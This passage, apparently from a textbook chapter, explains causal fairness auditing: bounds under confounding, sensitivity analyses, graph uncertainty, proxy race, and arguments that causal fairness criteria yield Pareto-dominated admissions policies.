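The two income equations in the section on counterfactual fairness fitted the same data but led to opposite conclusions about the same person. An example with a two-valued feature shows how far apart such conclusions can be. Suppose a college admits everyone who passes a test, and 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 pass. Suppose also that group membership shares no causes with any other variable, so each type of applicant in the table makes up the same share of both groups.

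| Type of applicant | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would pass in either group | 40% | 0% |
| Would pass only in group 0 | 20% | 60% |
| Would pass only in group 1 | 0% | 40% |
| Would fail in either group | 40% | 0% |

Both worlds produce the same pass rates, and in both, belonging to group 1 lowers the pass rate by 20 percentage points on average. But in World 1, a third of the group 1 applicants who failed would have passed had they belonged to group 0, and in World 2 all of them would have. Mixtures of the two worlds give every fraction in between.

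The monotonicity assumption from the tutoring example would give a single answer here too. If belonging to group 1 never helps anyone pass, only World 1 is possible. However, no number of test results could confirm that assumption.

If hidden causes may also link group membership to the test, with no limit on how strongly, the types no longer have to be equally common in both groups. The share of failed group 1 applicants who would have passed could then be anything from 0% to 100%.

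### Bounds instead of a single answer

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, responded to this problem by calculating a range for counterfactual fairness instead of a single value. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, extended the approach to path-specific criteria. Their general measure is

P(Ŷ = 1 after changing A along the chosen routes | what we know) − P(Ŷ = 1 | what we know)

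If the chosen routes are all the causal routes from A, and we know each person's group and features, this measures counterfactual fairness. If the only route is the direct one and we condition on nothing, it measures average direct discrimination. The bounds come from four steps:

1. For each variable, list every possible function of its direct causes. A feature with two values and one two-valued cause has four, which are the four types in the table.
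2. Treat the share of people with each combination of functions as unknown.
3. Require these shares to reproduce the recorded frequencies.
4. Find the smallest and largest effects that any permitted shares could produce.

The search covers every causal model that has the assumed graph and fits the data, so the bounds are as narrow as they can be without further assumptions. In the test example, they would be 33% and 100% for group 1 applicants who failed. Both bounds are above zero, so an auditor can conclude, without choosing between the worlds, that the college violates counterfactual fairness. If the bounds had been −5 and 30 points, the auditor could not have determined whether it does.

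The method needs a known graph and features with a limited number of values. It also quickly becomes computationally demanding, because even a two-valued feature with three two-valued causes has 256 possible functions relating the causes to the feature.

Recorded background features can narrow the bounds. Suppose 70% of patients would survive without a drug and 80% with it. The share of all patients who would live without the drug but die with it could then be from 0% to 20%. Suppose also that a recorded trait divides the patients into two halves. In one half, the drug lowers survival from 90% to 60%, so it kills between 30% and 40% of them. In the other, it raises survival from 50% to 100% and kills nobody. Averaging the two halves narrows the range for all patients to between 15% and 20%.

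*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds of this kind to separate a treatment's direct harm from the harm it does through a mediator such as toxicity. In one example, the treatment harms half the patients directly and the other half through the mediator. Each harm is offset by a benefit through the other route, so nobody is worse off overall. As in the tutoring example, even a randomized trial would not reveal these shares exactly.

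Like harm, counterfactual fairness concerns individuals, although Yan and colleagues distinguish harm from causal fairness, which they describe as concerned with disparities between groups. The share of applicants who lose a place because of their group is the same kind of quantity as harm, so the same arithmetic would apply to it, given an estimate of the average effect of group membership.

### An overcorrected test score

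Bounds that allow for any amount of hidden confounding are often too wide to use. The alternative is to calculate how much a particular amount of confounding would change the estimate.

Suppose a test score X depends on group membership A, on the quality of schools in the applicant's home region, C, and on other factors, U:

X = A + C + U

C is not in the file. It averages 0 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1, but A does not cause it, so a person's C would be the same if they belonged to the other group. U averages 0 in both groups.

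A developer who wants a counterfactually fair predictor regresses the score X on A and uses the residual, as in the Level 3 law school model. The average score is 0 in group 0 and 1.5 in group 1, so the regression attributes the whole 1.5-point difference to A, although A causes only 1 point of it. The developer's supposedly fair score is therefore X − 1.5A.

A member of group 1 with a score of 1.6 has a residual of 0.1. In group 0, the same person would have scored 1 point lower, at 0.6, and the developer would have subtracted nothing, leaving a residual of 0.6. If the cut-off is 0.5, the college refuses this applicant but would have admitted them in group 0. Every member of group 1 has a residual half a point lower than they would have had in group 0. The correct score for this applicant, X − A, would be 0.6 in either group.

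Comparing group averages would not expose the mistake, because the developer's residual averages 0 in both groups, while the counterfactually fair score averages 0.5 in group 1. Someone who considers the regional difference unjust may want to remove it too, but subtracting a group average has the same drawback as in the neighbourhood example.

The regression would also give 1.5 if A caused the whole gap, or if A caused 2 points and group 1 came from regions with worse schools. If δ is the part of the gap due to hidden causes, changing a person's group changes the developer's residual by δ, whatever the person's score. An analyst who cannot measure δ can recalculate the decisions for several plausible values and see which applicants' decisions change.

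### Hidden causes that link two features

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, by Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, addresses a related problem in which the hidden cause affects two features but is unrelated to A. Its main example is again the law school data, with race as the protected attribute, but in its graph GPA also affects the LSAT score. The usual method assumes that the error terms of GPA and LSAT are independent, which would fail if something like family support raised both.

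The sensitivity parameter is p, the correlation between the errors. For a given p, the method works as follows:

1. Fit the equations with independent errors (Model A), and train a predictor on the residuals.
2. Fit the same equations again, with a correlation of p between the errors (Model B).
3. Treat Model B as the truth, and use it to calculate the GPA and LSAT score that each student would have had as a member of another race.
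4. Convert these counterfactual results into residuals with Model A's equations, and give them to the predictor.
5. Average the squared difference between the actual and counterfactual predictions.

The result would be zero if Model A were correct. The analyst sets a limit, p_max, on the size of the correlation. With two features, the researchers assume the worst case occurs at the limit. With more features, the correlations may not all be able to reach the limit at once. For example, if one of three correlations must be zero, the other two cannot both exceed 0.71. The method then searches for the worst permitted combination by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the correlations to increase unfairness. An analyst can also start with an unacceptable level of unfairness and ask experts whether the correlation needed to produce it is plausible.

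On the law school data, unfairness rose noticeably as soon as p moved away from zero, then grew only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones. The researchers suspect that the initial jump came from equations that did not quite fit the data, and that a further rise when p exceeded 0.9 came from numerical instability. The pattern was similar on the second dataset, a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, where the task was to predict their health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organization, with race as the protected attribute.

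There is a reason to take their suspicion about the jump seriously. Suppose that

GPA = −A + ε₁

LSAT = 0.5 × GPA + ε₂

where both errors have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.3. Regressing LSAT on GPA and A gives coefficients of 0.8 and 0.3 instead of 0.5 and 0. Yet moving a student from group 1 to group 0 raises GPA by 1 and LSAT by 0.5, so the residual changes by 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0. The two mistakes cancel, and the predictor stays fair. In a simple linear model like this one, correlated errors do no harm unless the developer also leaves out an arrow from A or gets something else wrong. The unfairness in the experiments may therefore owe as much to poorly fitting equations as to confounding.

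In both datasets, the fair predictor was less unfair at every level of confounding than two ordinary models, one trained on all the features and the other on all the features except race. But this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers measured the ordinary models' unfairness by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by how much those predictions would change under Model B.

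### Hidden causes that link the attribute to other variables

The test score example needs a method that allows A itself to share causes with other variables. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) provides one for direct, indirect and spurious effects. It adds to the standard fairness model hidden causes that A may share with the confounders, mediators and outcome.

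The sensitivity parameter, Γ, is at least 1. When A has two values, no value of the hidden cause may be more than Γ times as common in one group as in the other, among people with the same recorded confounders. If Γ is 1, the hidden cause is distributed the same way in both groups of such people, so it causes no confounding.

For example, suppose the groups are equally large, 40% of group 1 has prior convictions, and we want to know how common prior convictions would be if everyone belonged to group 1. Without confounding, the answer is 40%. With Γ = 2, the formula gives a range of 30% to 55%. At the upper end, people in group 0 are more likely to have the kind of background that leads to convictions, so 70% of them would have prior convictions if they belonged to group 1. Averaging this with the 40% for group 1 gives 55%.

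Schröder and colleagues bound each effect by expressing it in terms of such quantities. They prove that no narrower bounds are possible for a given Γ. They also use the bounds to train a "robust" neural network, which must keep the worst-case value of each effect below a limit. A "naive" network must meet the limit only under the assumption that there is no hidden confounding. The table gives the average bounds on each effect in one set of synthetic data, where a hidden cause affected both the attribute and the outcome.

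| Model | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Naive | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Robust | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

The naive constraint removed most of the indirect effect but left a direct one. That direct effect varied a lot between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the robust model's advantage is clearer in the averages than in any single run. In these simulations, the bounds contained the true effects whenever Γ was large enough.

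Schröder and colleagues also predicted the prison sentences of drug offenders from a US survey of inmates. The unconstrained model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the robust model predicted similar sentences for both groups. The constraint changed the predictions, but nobody can check whether Γ was large enough, because the true effects in the survey are unknown. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of real data.

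### Errors in labels and samples

An audit can go wrong even without hidden causes if labels differ from the outcome of interest, people are missing from the data, or policies affect the outcome. For example, a bank that charges one group higher interest makes that group more likely to default. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) apply sensitivity analysis to these three problems in *The Fragility of Fairness*. Every benchmark dataset they reviewed had at least one of the problems, and 61% had all three.

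Their software needs only the group, label and prediction for each person, plus a causal graph of the suspected problem and a limit on the problem's size. It searches for the most extreme value a fairness measure could take given the data. With the right settings, it reproduces the COMPAS bounds that Fogliato and colleagues derived by hand.

One analysis of a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult census data allowed for up to 5% of labels being wrong and up to 5% of the population being missing. The upper bound on the violation reached its largest possible value, so passing the test put no limit on how far the true error rates could differ between groups.

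Such small errors can matter so much because the limit on errors applies to the whole population, and all the errors may fall on one small set of people. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 people are in group 1 and have a recorded label of Y = 1, and that up to 50 labels may be wrong. All 40 of those labels could be wrong, and the only people in group 1 whose true label is positive could be 10 whom the model rejected. The group's true positive rate would then be zero, whatever the recorded rate was. This is a worst case, and real errors are rarely so concentrated.

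Across 14 datasets, demographic parity, which does not use the label, was the most robust criterion and predictive parity the least.

Assumptions can greatly narrow the bounds. When Fawkes and colleagues assumed that label errors in COMPAS were unrelated to the features, the uncertainty in the false negative rate disappeared. They warn that an unrealistic assumption of this kind creates a "false sense of security", and advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible.

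### Uncertainty about the graph

All of these methods take the causal graph as given. If experts cannot agree on one, an analyst can use a causal discovery algorithm to search for graphs that fit the associations in the data. The algorithm usually finds several that fit equally well.

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, measure how much uncertainty about the causal graph affects counterfactual fairness. They resample the data many times, run a causal discovery algorithm on each sample and collect every graph that fits. For each graph, they calculate what each person's features would have been in the other group and count how many predictions change.

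The test used synthetic data with an attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. The table shows how many of a logistic regression's negative predictions would become positive if A changed from 0 to 1.

| Restriction on the graphs | Average share that would change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0–60% |
| A cannot be an effect of the features | 57.9% | 50–67% |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 0.4% | 0–7% |
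| No arrow from A to X₂ | 18.4% | 0–59% |

Without restrictions, the range includes zero because in some graphs the arrow runs from a feature to A, so changing A has no effect on that feature. Ruling out those graphs gives a confident finding of unfairness. Ruling out the arrow from A to X₁ instead gives an equally confident finding of fairness from the same data and classifier. A narrow range therefore means only that the permitted graphs give similar results, and they may all contain the same error.

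The results for real data also depended on the restrictions. On the Adult data, unrestricted graphs suggested no discrimination against women, but with high uncertainty. Once the researchers specified that sex, race, age and native country could not be effects of the other variables, the method found unfairness to women with high confidence. On the COMPAS data, with a similar restriction, 27% to 42% of white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have been predicted to reoffend if they had been black. The share depended on the type of classifier, and none of the classifiers used race directly.

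That restriction is easy to defend, since a criminal record does not change a person's race. But the method also assumes there are no hidden causes, so its ranges would not include the error in the test score example.

In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) compared causal graphs from four discovery algorithms with one drawn with a medical expert. Their data covered 299 heart failure patients, with gender as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. The expert's graph had 27 links between variables. The most successful algorithm found 10 of these and added 3 that the expert's graph lacked.

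They then estimated the effects of gender under the expert's graph and under the graph from one algorithm, FCI. The direct effect was −6.9 percentage points under the expert's graph and +3.2 under FCI's, and the indirect effect also changed sign. These reversals are weak evidence that the choice of graph matters, because the standard deviations under the expert's graph were over 39 points and neither direct effect was distinguishable from zero.

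The difference in how the two graphs classified the variables is more informative. In the expert's graph, features such as blood pressure and diabetes were mediators, so their contributions counted as indirect effects of gender. In the FCI graph, all of these features except ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) were confounders, so their contributions counted as spurious. An auditor who considers only indirect effects unfair would reach different conclusions from the two graphs, even with unlimited data. The expert's graph is also a questionable standard, because it relies on one person's judgement and the medical literature, and it contains loops, which the usual definition of a causal graph forbids.

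### When the protected attribute is a guess

In the cases so far, A was recorded. But US law generally bars lenders from collecting race for loans other than mortgages, and auditors often estimate it from a person's name and address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested the consequences of estimating race in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, using data on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where voter records include self-reported race. They matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postcode area.

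When voters were grouped by self-reported race, black voters' monthly premiums were $2.66 higher than white voters'. The researchers then replaced self-reported race with each voter's most likely race given their name and address. These labels matched self-reported race for 74% of the people labelled black and 86% of those labelled white.

Mislabelling on its own shrinks the gap, because each labelled group becomes a mixture of races. If everyone paid the average premium for their true race, the people labelled black would pay on average $2.08 more than the true white average. The people labelled white would pay $0.37 more than that average, because some of them belong to groups with higher premiums. The measured gap would be the difference, $1.71.

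The gap between the labelled groups was $3.42, larger than the true gap, probably because the labelling errors are related to premiums. The method relies partly on address, so it tends to label white residents of mostly black areas as black and black residents of mostly white areas as white. Labelled race therefore partly measures neighbourhood, which also affects premiums. After adjustment for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with estimated race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

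Premiums in these data vary only with postcode area, age and gender, so errors related to address may matter more than they would for an insurer that also uses driving records. But the direction of the error is hard to predict in any setting. For example, the adjusted gap for Asian voters was almost the same with either measure. Xin and colleagues advise treating such audits as diagnostic, and suggest that a trusted third party could hold data on race and run the analysis without revealing those data to the insurer.

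### Software and the order of work

Software can make a causal audit look more routine than it is. Mahajan, in *CausalFairnessInAction*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes a Python package that calculates direct, indirect and spurious effects, a causal breakdown of error rates, and counterfactual fairness. The user supplies lists of mediators and confounders, and for counterfactual fairness a complete graph. (The package calls its breakdown of error rates "counterfactual equalized odds", although it varies the protected attribute and not the decision.)

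On the Adult data, a model predicted high incomes for women 20.3 percentage points less often than for men, and the package attributed 16.5 of those points to a direct effect of sex. The package had to leave out the mediators to break down the error rates, and the model then made the same prediction for everyone.

For a model of law school grades, the package estimated direct and indirect effects of race totaling almost a full grade point, but it also classified the model as counterfactually fair, with an average change of only 0.001. Mahajan interprets this as a difference between group and individual fairness. That is hard to accept because the analysis assumed no confounders, and under that assumption the average individual change should equal the total effect. The package had no sensitivity analysis when Mahajan described it, so a user would have to combine it with other tools to find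 out how much hidden causes affect the results.

The table lists steps an analyst can take, with the assumptions each one needs.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Compare estimated group membership with self-reports from a sample | The sample is representative, including of people who prefer not to answer |
| Repeat the audit under every graph that experts consider plausible | The true graph is one of them |
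| Calculate bounds from the recorded frequencies | The graph is correct, and the features have few values |
| Narrow the bounds by assuming that membership in a group never helps | There are no exceptions, which no data can confirm |
| Limit the strength of hidden causes, and raise the limit until the verdict changes | Somebody can judge whether a limit is plausible |
| Train a predictor to be fair in the worst case | The hidden causes are within the chosen limit |

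An analyst who adds assumptions one at a time can see which of them produces the verdict. To judge whether a limit is plausible, the analyst can leave out a recorded cause and see how much the estimate changes. Suppose the college in the test score example has recorded parental education, and leaving it out of the regression changes the estimated effect of A by 0.2 points. A hidden cause would then have to be two and a half times as influential to produce an error of 0.5 points. Someone who knows the schools would have to judge whether regional school quality could be that influential.

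## What causal criteria cost in decisions

Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that imposing a causal fairness criterion usually leads to a worse policy. They prove that, for most such criteria, a decision maker who imposes one could almost always have chosen another policy that serves all of their goals better.

### Dominated policies

Their example is a college that knows each applicant's race and test score and has too few places for everyone. All the officials want students who will graduate, and none of them objects to admitting more students from an underrepresented group, group 1. They disagree only about how much diversity matters. To an official, the value of admitting an applicant is

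P(Y(1) = 1 | race, score) + λ × (1 for group 1, 0 for group 0)

where Y(1) is whether the applicant would graduate if admitted, and λ, which is zero or more, is the weight the official gives to diversity.

Suppose policy P produces 60 graduates and admits 40 students from group 1, while policy Q produces 65 graduates and admits 45. Every official prefers Q, so P is strongly Pareto dominated. Ordinary Pareto domination requires only that some official prefers the alternative and none prefers the original. If Q produced 58 graduates instead, officials with λ below 0.4 would prefer P and those with λ above 0.4 would prefer Q, so neither policy would dominate. The policies that no alternative dominates form the Pareto frontier.

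Every policy on the frontier applies a single cut-off within each group. If a college rejects an applicant and admits someone from the same group who is less likely to graduate, swapping the two produces more graduates without reducing diversity.

### Why fair policies are almost always dominated

The first theorem covers counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness, and versions of path-specific fairness that compare people who share only some of their features. It assumes that officials agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. Under these assumptions, any policy that satisfies one of these criteria is strongly dominated for almost every possible population of applicants.

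In the proof, the college sets one cut-off for each of two groups but must meet three requirements. It must fill its places, and counterfactual equalized odds requires it to admit the same share of each group's future graduates and the same share of each group's applicants who would not graduate. The first two requirements normally fix both cut-offs, so the college cannot adjust them to meet the third. The admission rates among applicants who would not graduate could match by coincidence, but adding a few weak applicants just above one cut-off would break the match.

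"Almost every" has a technical meaning here. A fair policy is on the frontier in some populations, but the probability of drawing one of them at random from a smooth range of possibilities is zero, just as a dart can land on the exact centre of a board but has zero probability of doing so.

The theorem does not quantify how much better the alternative is, and it applies only to exact equality. If a college accepts a gap of up to 2 percentage points, a frontier policy with a gap of 1 point passes, and populations that allow such a policy need not be rare. The problem is not specific to causal criteria, since the same argument works for ordinary equalized odds. Counterfactual predictive parity is a partial exception because it imposes only one condition, and the two cut-offs can sometimes satisfy both that condition and the limit on places. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that it too leads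 to dominated policies in some common cases where group 1 has a lower average chance of graduating.

### When everyone must have the same chance

The second theorem concerns counterfactual fairness, and path-specific fairness when it compares people with identical features. Under certain conditions, the only policy that satisfies these criteria is a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance.

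Suppose scores are either high or low, and high scorers in group 0 have the best chance of admission, 80%. If they had belonged to group 1, 60% of them would still have had high scores and 40% would have had low ones. Counterfactual fairness requires

80% = 0.6 × (chance for high scorers in group 1) + 0.4 × (chance for low scorers in group 1)

Neither chance can exceed 80%, so both must equal 80%. Low scorers in group 0 would have had an 80% chance in group 1, whatever they would have scored there, so their chance in group 0 must also be 80%.

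The argument requires that changing an applicant's race could turn any score into any other. If the college also knows something that race does not affect, such as age in this model, it can admit people by age but still not by score. The theorem does not apply if changing race would shift everyone's score by the same amount. The college could then satisfy counterfactual fairness by lowering one group's cut-off by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare.

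For path-specific fairness, the result also depends on whether the definition changes the race that the committee sees. The proof changes it along with the score. In the earlier calculation for the test-coaching route, the committee still saw the applicant's actual race. Under that version, the college must hold a lottery within each group, but the odds can differ between groups.

### The admissions simulation

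Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants, a third of them in group 1, for a college that could admit half. Group 1 had fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowered its preparation and test scores. For each causal criterion, the researchers found the fair policy with the highest value to an official with λ = 1/4. All of these policies were strongly dominated. For counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness along the coaching route, the best fair policy was the lottery.

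The lottery admits about 16,700 students from group 1, and the simulation's equations imply that about 62% of all admitted students would graduate. If the college instead admitted the top-scoring half of each group, it would admit just as many students from group 1, and by a rough calculation about three quarters of all admitted students would graduate. It could then give a few more places to group 1 and still have a higher graduation rate than the lottery.

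A later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) repeats the exercise with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. It maps all the policies that satisfy each criterion, not just the best one, and none reaches the frontier. This check is not independent, because all four researchers behind the first simulation were also on this team.

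The lottery result depends on the E × M term in the score equation from the coaching example, 50 + 4E + 4M + E × M, where E is educational opportunity and M is preparation. Moving an applicant from group 1 to group 0 raises E and M by 1 each, which raises the score by 9 + E + M. The committee cannot see E or M, so it cannot tell what an applicant's score would have been in the other group. Without the E × M term, the increase would be exactly 8 points for everyone. A cut-off 8 points lower for group 1 would then be both counterfactually fair and on the Pareto frontier.

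Whether counterfactual fairness allows a college to select on test scores depends on the same untestable assumption as the law school predictor that used residuals.

### Biased records and missing outcomes

In this argument, benefit depends on whether students would really graduate. Suppose instead that examiners wrongly fail half of the group 1 students who deserve a degree. Each group has 100 strong applicants and 100 weaker ones. Under fair marking, 80% of the strong applicants and 50% of the weaker ones would graduate. The college has 200 places.

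| Policy | Students from group 1 | Recorded graduates | Graduates under fair marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit all of group 0 | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| Admit the strong applicants from both groups | 100 | 120 | 160 |
| Hold a lottery | 100 | 98 | 130 |

Under fair marking, admitting all of group 0 produces no more graduates than the lottery, and the admitted class is less diverse. The policy appears to be on the frontier because it produces the most graduates according to the records.

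The lottery does worse than the second policy in both columns, despite the bias. The examiners treat everyone in group 1 alike, so the records still rank that group's members correctly. If the examiners failed only students from one district, the records would rank those students below less able members of their own group, and a policy that looked dominated might be efficient.

Biased test scores do less damage if graduation records are accurate. Officials who use scores to estimate students' chances of graduating, with a separate estimate for each race, will notice if students from group 1 graduate more often than expected from their scores. But if the test understates the ability of only some members of the group, officials can correct the group's average error but not the errors for individual students.

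Officials also never see whether rejected applicants would have graduated, so they can only estimate it. The theorem proves that a better policy exists, but officials may not be able to find it. If the label is bad enough, a constraint can even bring them closer to that policy, as equal opportunity did in the worked case based on Blum and Stangl's theorem.

The first theorem also does not fully cover the admissions example. It treats each applicant's value as fixed while the distribution of outcomes varies, but in that example the value includes the chance of graduating, which changes with the distribution. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe the general version, in which value can change this way, as an open problem. They prove it for counterfactual equalized odds when each group's chances of graduating follow a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of distributions over values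 between 0 and 1.

### Whether fairness may cost something

"Dominated" here means worse in the officials' judgment, whereas the Pareto principle usually concerns the people a decision affects. In an example from *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), two people have losses of 1 and 2 under one option and 3 each under another, so both are better off with the first. Replacing the college's lottery with cut-offs is not a Pareto improvement in this usual sense, because low-scoring applicants lose their chance of admission.

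The theorems also don't account for people who care about how the college reaches its decisions. In the simulation, an official who cared only about graduation would require a slightly higher score from group 1, because its members are less prepared on average than members of group 0 with the same score. An applicant from group 1 could reasonably object to being rejected with a score that would have been high enough in group 0, even if the policy produces more graduates. Someone who accepts that objection wants to rule out some ways of pursuing the officials' goals, and should expect the college to meet those goals less fully as a result.

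*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) defends a similar position for decisions that several agents share. It compares policies that maximize a standard measure of the agents' welfare with policies that give them an equal voice, and proves that neither kind is guaranteed to dominate the other. It also argues that treating the welfare measure as sufficient is itself a moral choice.

The law may also rule out the better alternative. Policies on the frontier generally need a separate cut-off for each race, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

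The theorems are therefore the strongest objection to adopting a causal criterion in order to help a disadvantaged group, since another policy would have helped that group more. They matter less to people who think it wrong in itself for race to influence a decision, but the lottery is a problem for these people too, because it removes the influence of race only by ignoring test scores.

### Choosing policies by their consequences

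Corbett-Davies and colleagues propose that decision makers list their goals, estimate how well each policy would serve them, and choose among the policies that cannot serve one goal better without serving another worse. They grant that a fair process might be valuable in itself or because it builds trust, but find that proponents of formal criteria have often not made that case.

Their argument is strongest when people do not compete for places. In US survey data, 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans have at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes, the screening threshold in one recommendation. To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for white patients. They would then fail to screen some Asian patients for whom the test is worthwhile and screen some white patients who do not need it.

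They also reanalysed the synthetic version of the health-spending data, with about 1,000 places in the extra-care programme. Their model predicted which patients would be in the top tenth for costs.

| Enrolment rule | High-cost patients enrolled | Black patients enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted chance of high costs | 758 | 205 |
| Equal false negative rates | 747 | 113 |

Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so the first rule missed a smaller share of high-cost patients in that group. Equalizing the share missed across groups meant setting a higher enrollment threshold for black patients. Black patients had lower costs among women aged 25 to 34, so there the same constraint raised the number of black patients enrolled. The constraint's effect depended on which group had higher recorded costs, not on which group was sicker.

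Corbett-Davies and colleagues treat label bias as a separate measurement problem. They endorse Obermeyer and colleagues' suggestion to predict patients' health instead of cost, but would go further and enrol the patients whom the programme would help most. They estimate that this benefit was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with a patient's number of chronic conditions. For risk assessment in criminal justice, they suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which may be less biased than drug arrests.

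This works well when a better measure is available, as it was at the hospital. It helps less when the only records are arrests, and any remaining bias carries over into estimates of a policy's consequences. If a label is accurate but reflects past injustice, better measurement changes nothing, and the decision maker has to give extra weight to the disadvantaged group, as the college does through λ. Somebody has to choose that weight, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues point to surveys that asked Americans how to balance competing goals when allocating government benefits.

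### Choosing a criterion for the context

Pluralists agree that no formal criterion is right everywhere, but they do not think decision makers should abandon such criteria. They consider a criterion appropriate where it reflects the principle of equality that matters in that setting. The principle might be that employers should judge all applicants on merit, or that everyone should have had a fair chance to acquire that merit. People with different moral theories can agree on such a principle, and therefore on a criterion.

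In one pluralist example, an employer uses a free and reasonably accurate aptitude test. Minority applicants are more often qualified than other applicants because discrimination by other employers leaves many good minority candidates without jobs.

| Group | Qualified applicants who pass | Unqualified applicants who pass | Qualified, of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 180 of 190 (95%) | 20 of 110 (18%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
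| Majority | 45 of 55 (82%) | 5 of 95 (5%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |

The test violates equalized odds. An employer could equalize the rates by turning away some minority applicants who passed, most of whom are qualified. Pluralists consider the test fair as it is, because it judges everyone on merit and reduces a disadvantage that other employers created.

A fair selection rule can also violate counterfactual fairness, and an unfair one can satisfy it. Suppose an internship requires fluent Spanish, and every applicant had the chance to learn it at school. Selecting on a Spanish exam violates the criterion, because some Hispanic applicants learned the language at home and might have failed the exam if they had not been Hispanic. A law school could satisfy the criterion by admitting only people who took a preparatory course, even if only one of two equally diverse local colleges offered it. Students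 at the other college would have had no chance to qualify, for reasons unrelated to their race.

A pluralist and a consequentialist could both approve of the aptitude test, for different reasons. They would disagree about a policy that served every goal but broke the relevant principle, such as requiring higher scores from group 1 in order to produce more graduates. Both need to know who is really qualified, which they would not learn from the ratings of prejudiced supervisors.
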